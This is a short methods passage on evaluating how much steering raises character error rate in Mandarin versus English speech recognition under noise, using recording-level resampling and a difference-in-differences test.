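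Error bars should come from resampling whole recordings, not frames. To test whether noise increases the harm from steering more in Mandarin than in English, the evaluator picks one steering strength and measures how much steering raises CER in each language, both on clean audio and at 0 decibels. For each language, the evaluator subtracts the rise on clean audio from the rise at 0 decibels, then tests the Mandarin result minus the English result.
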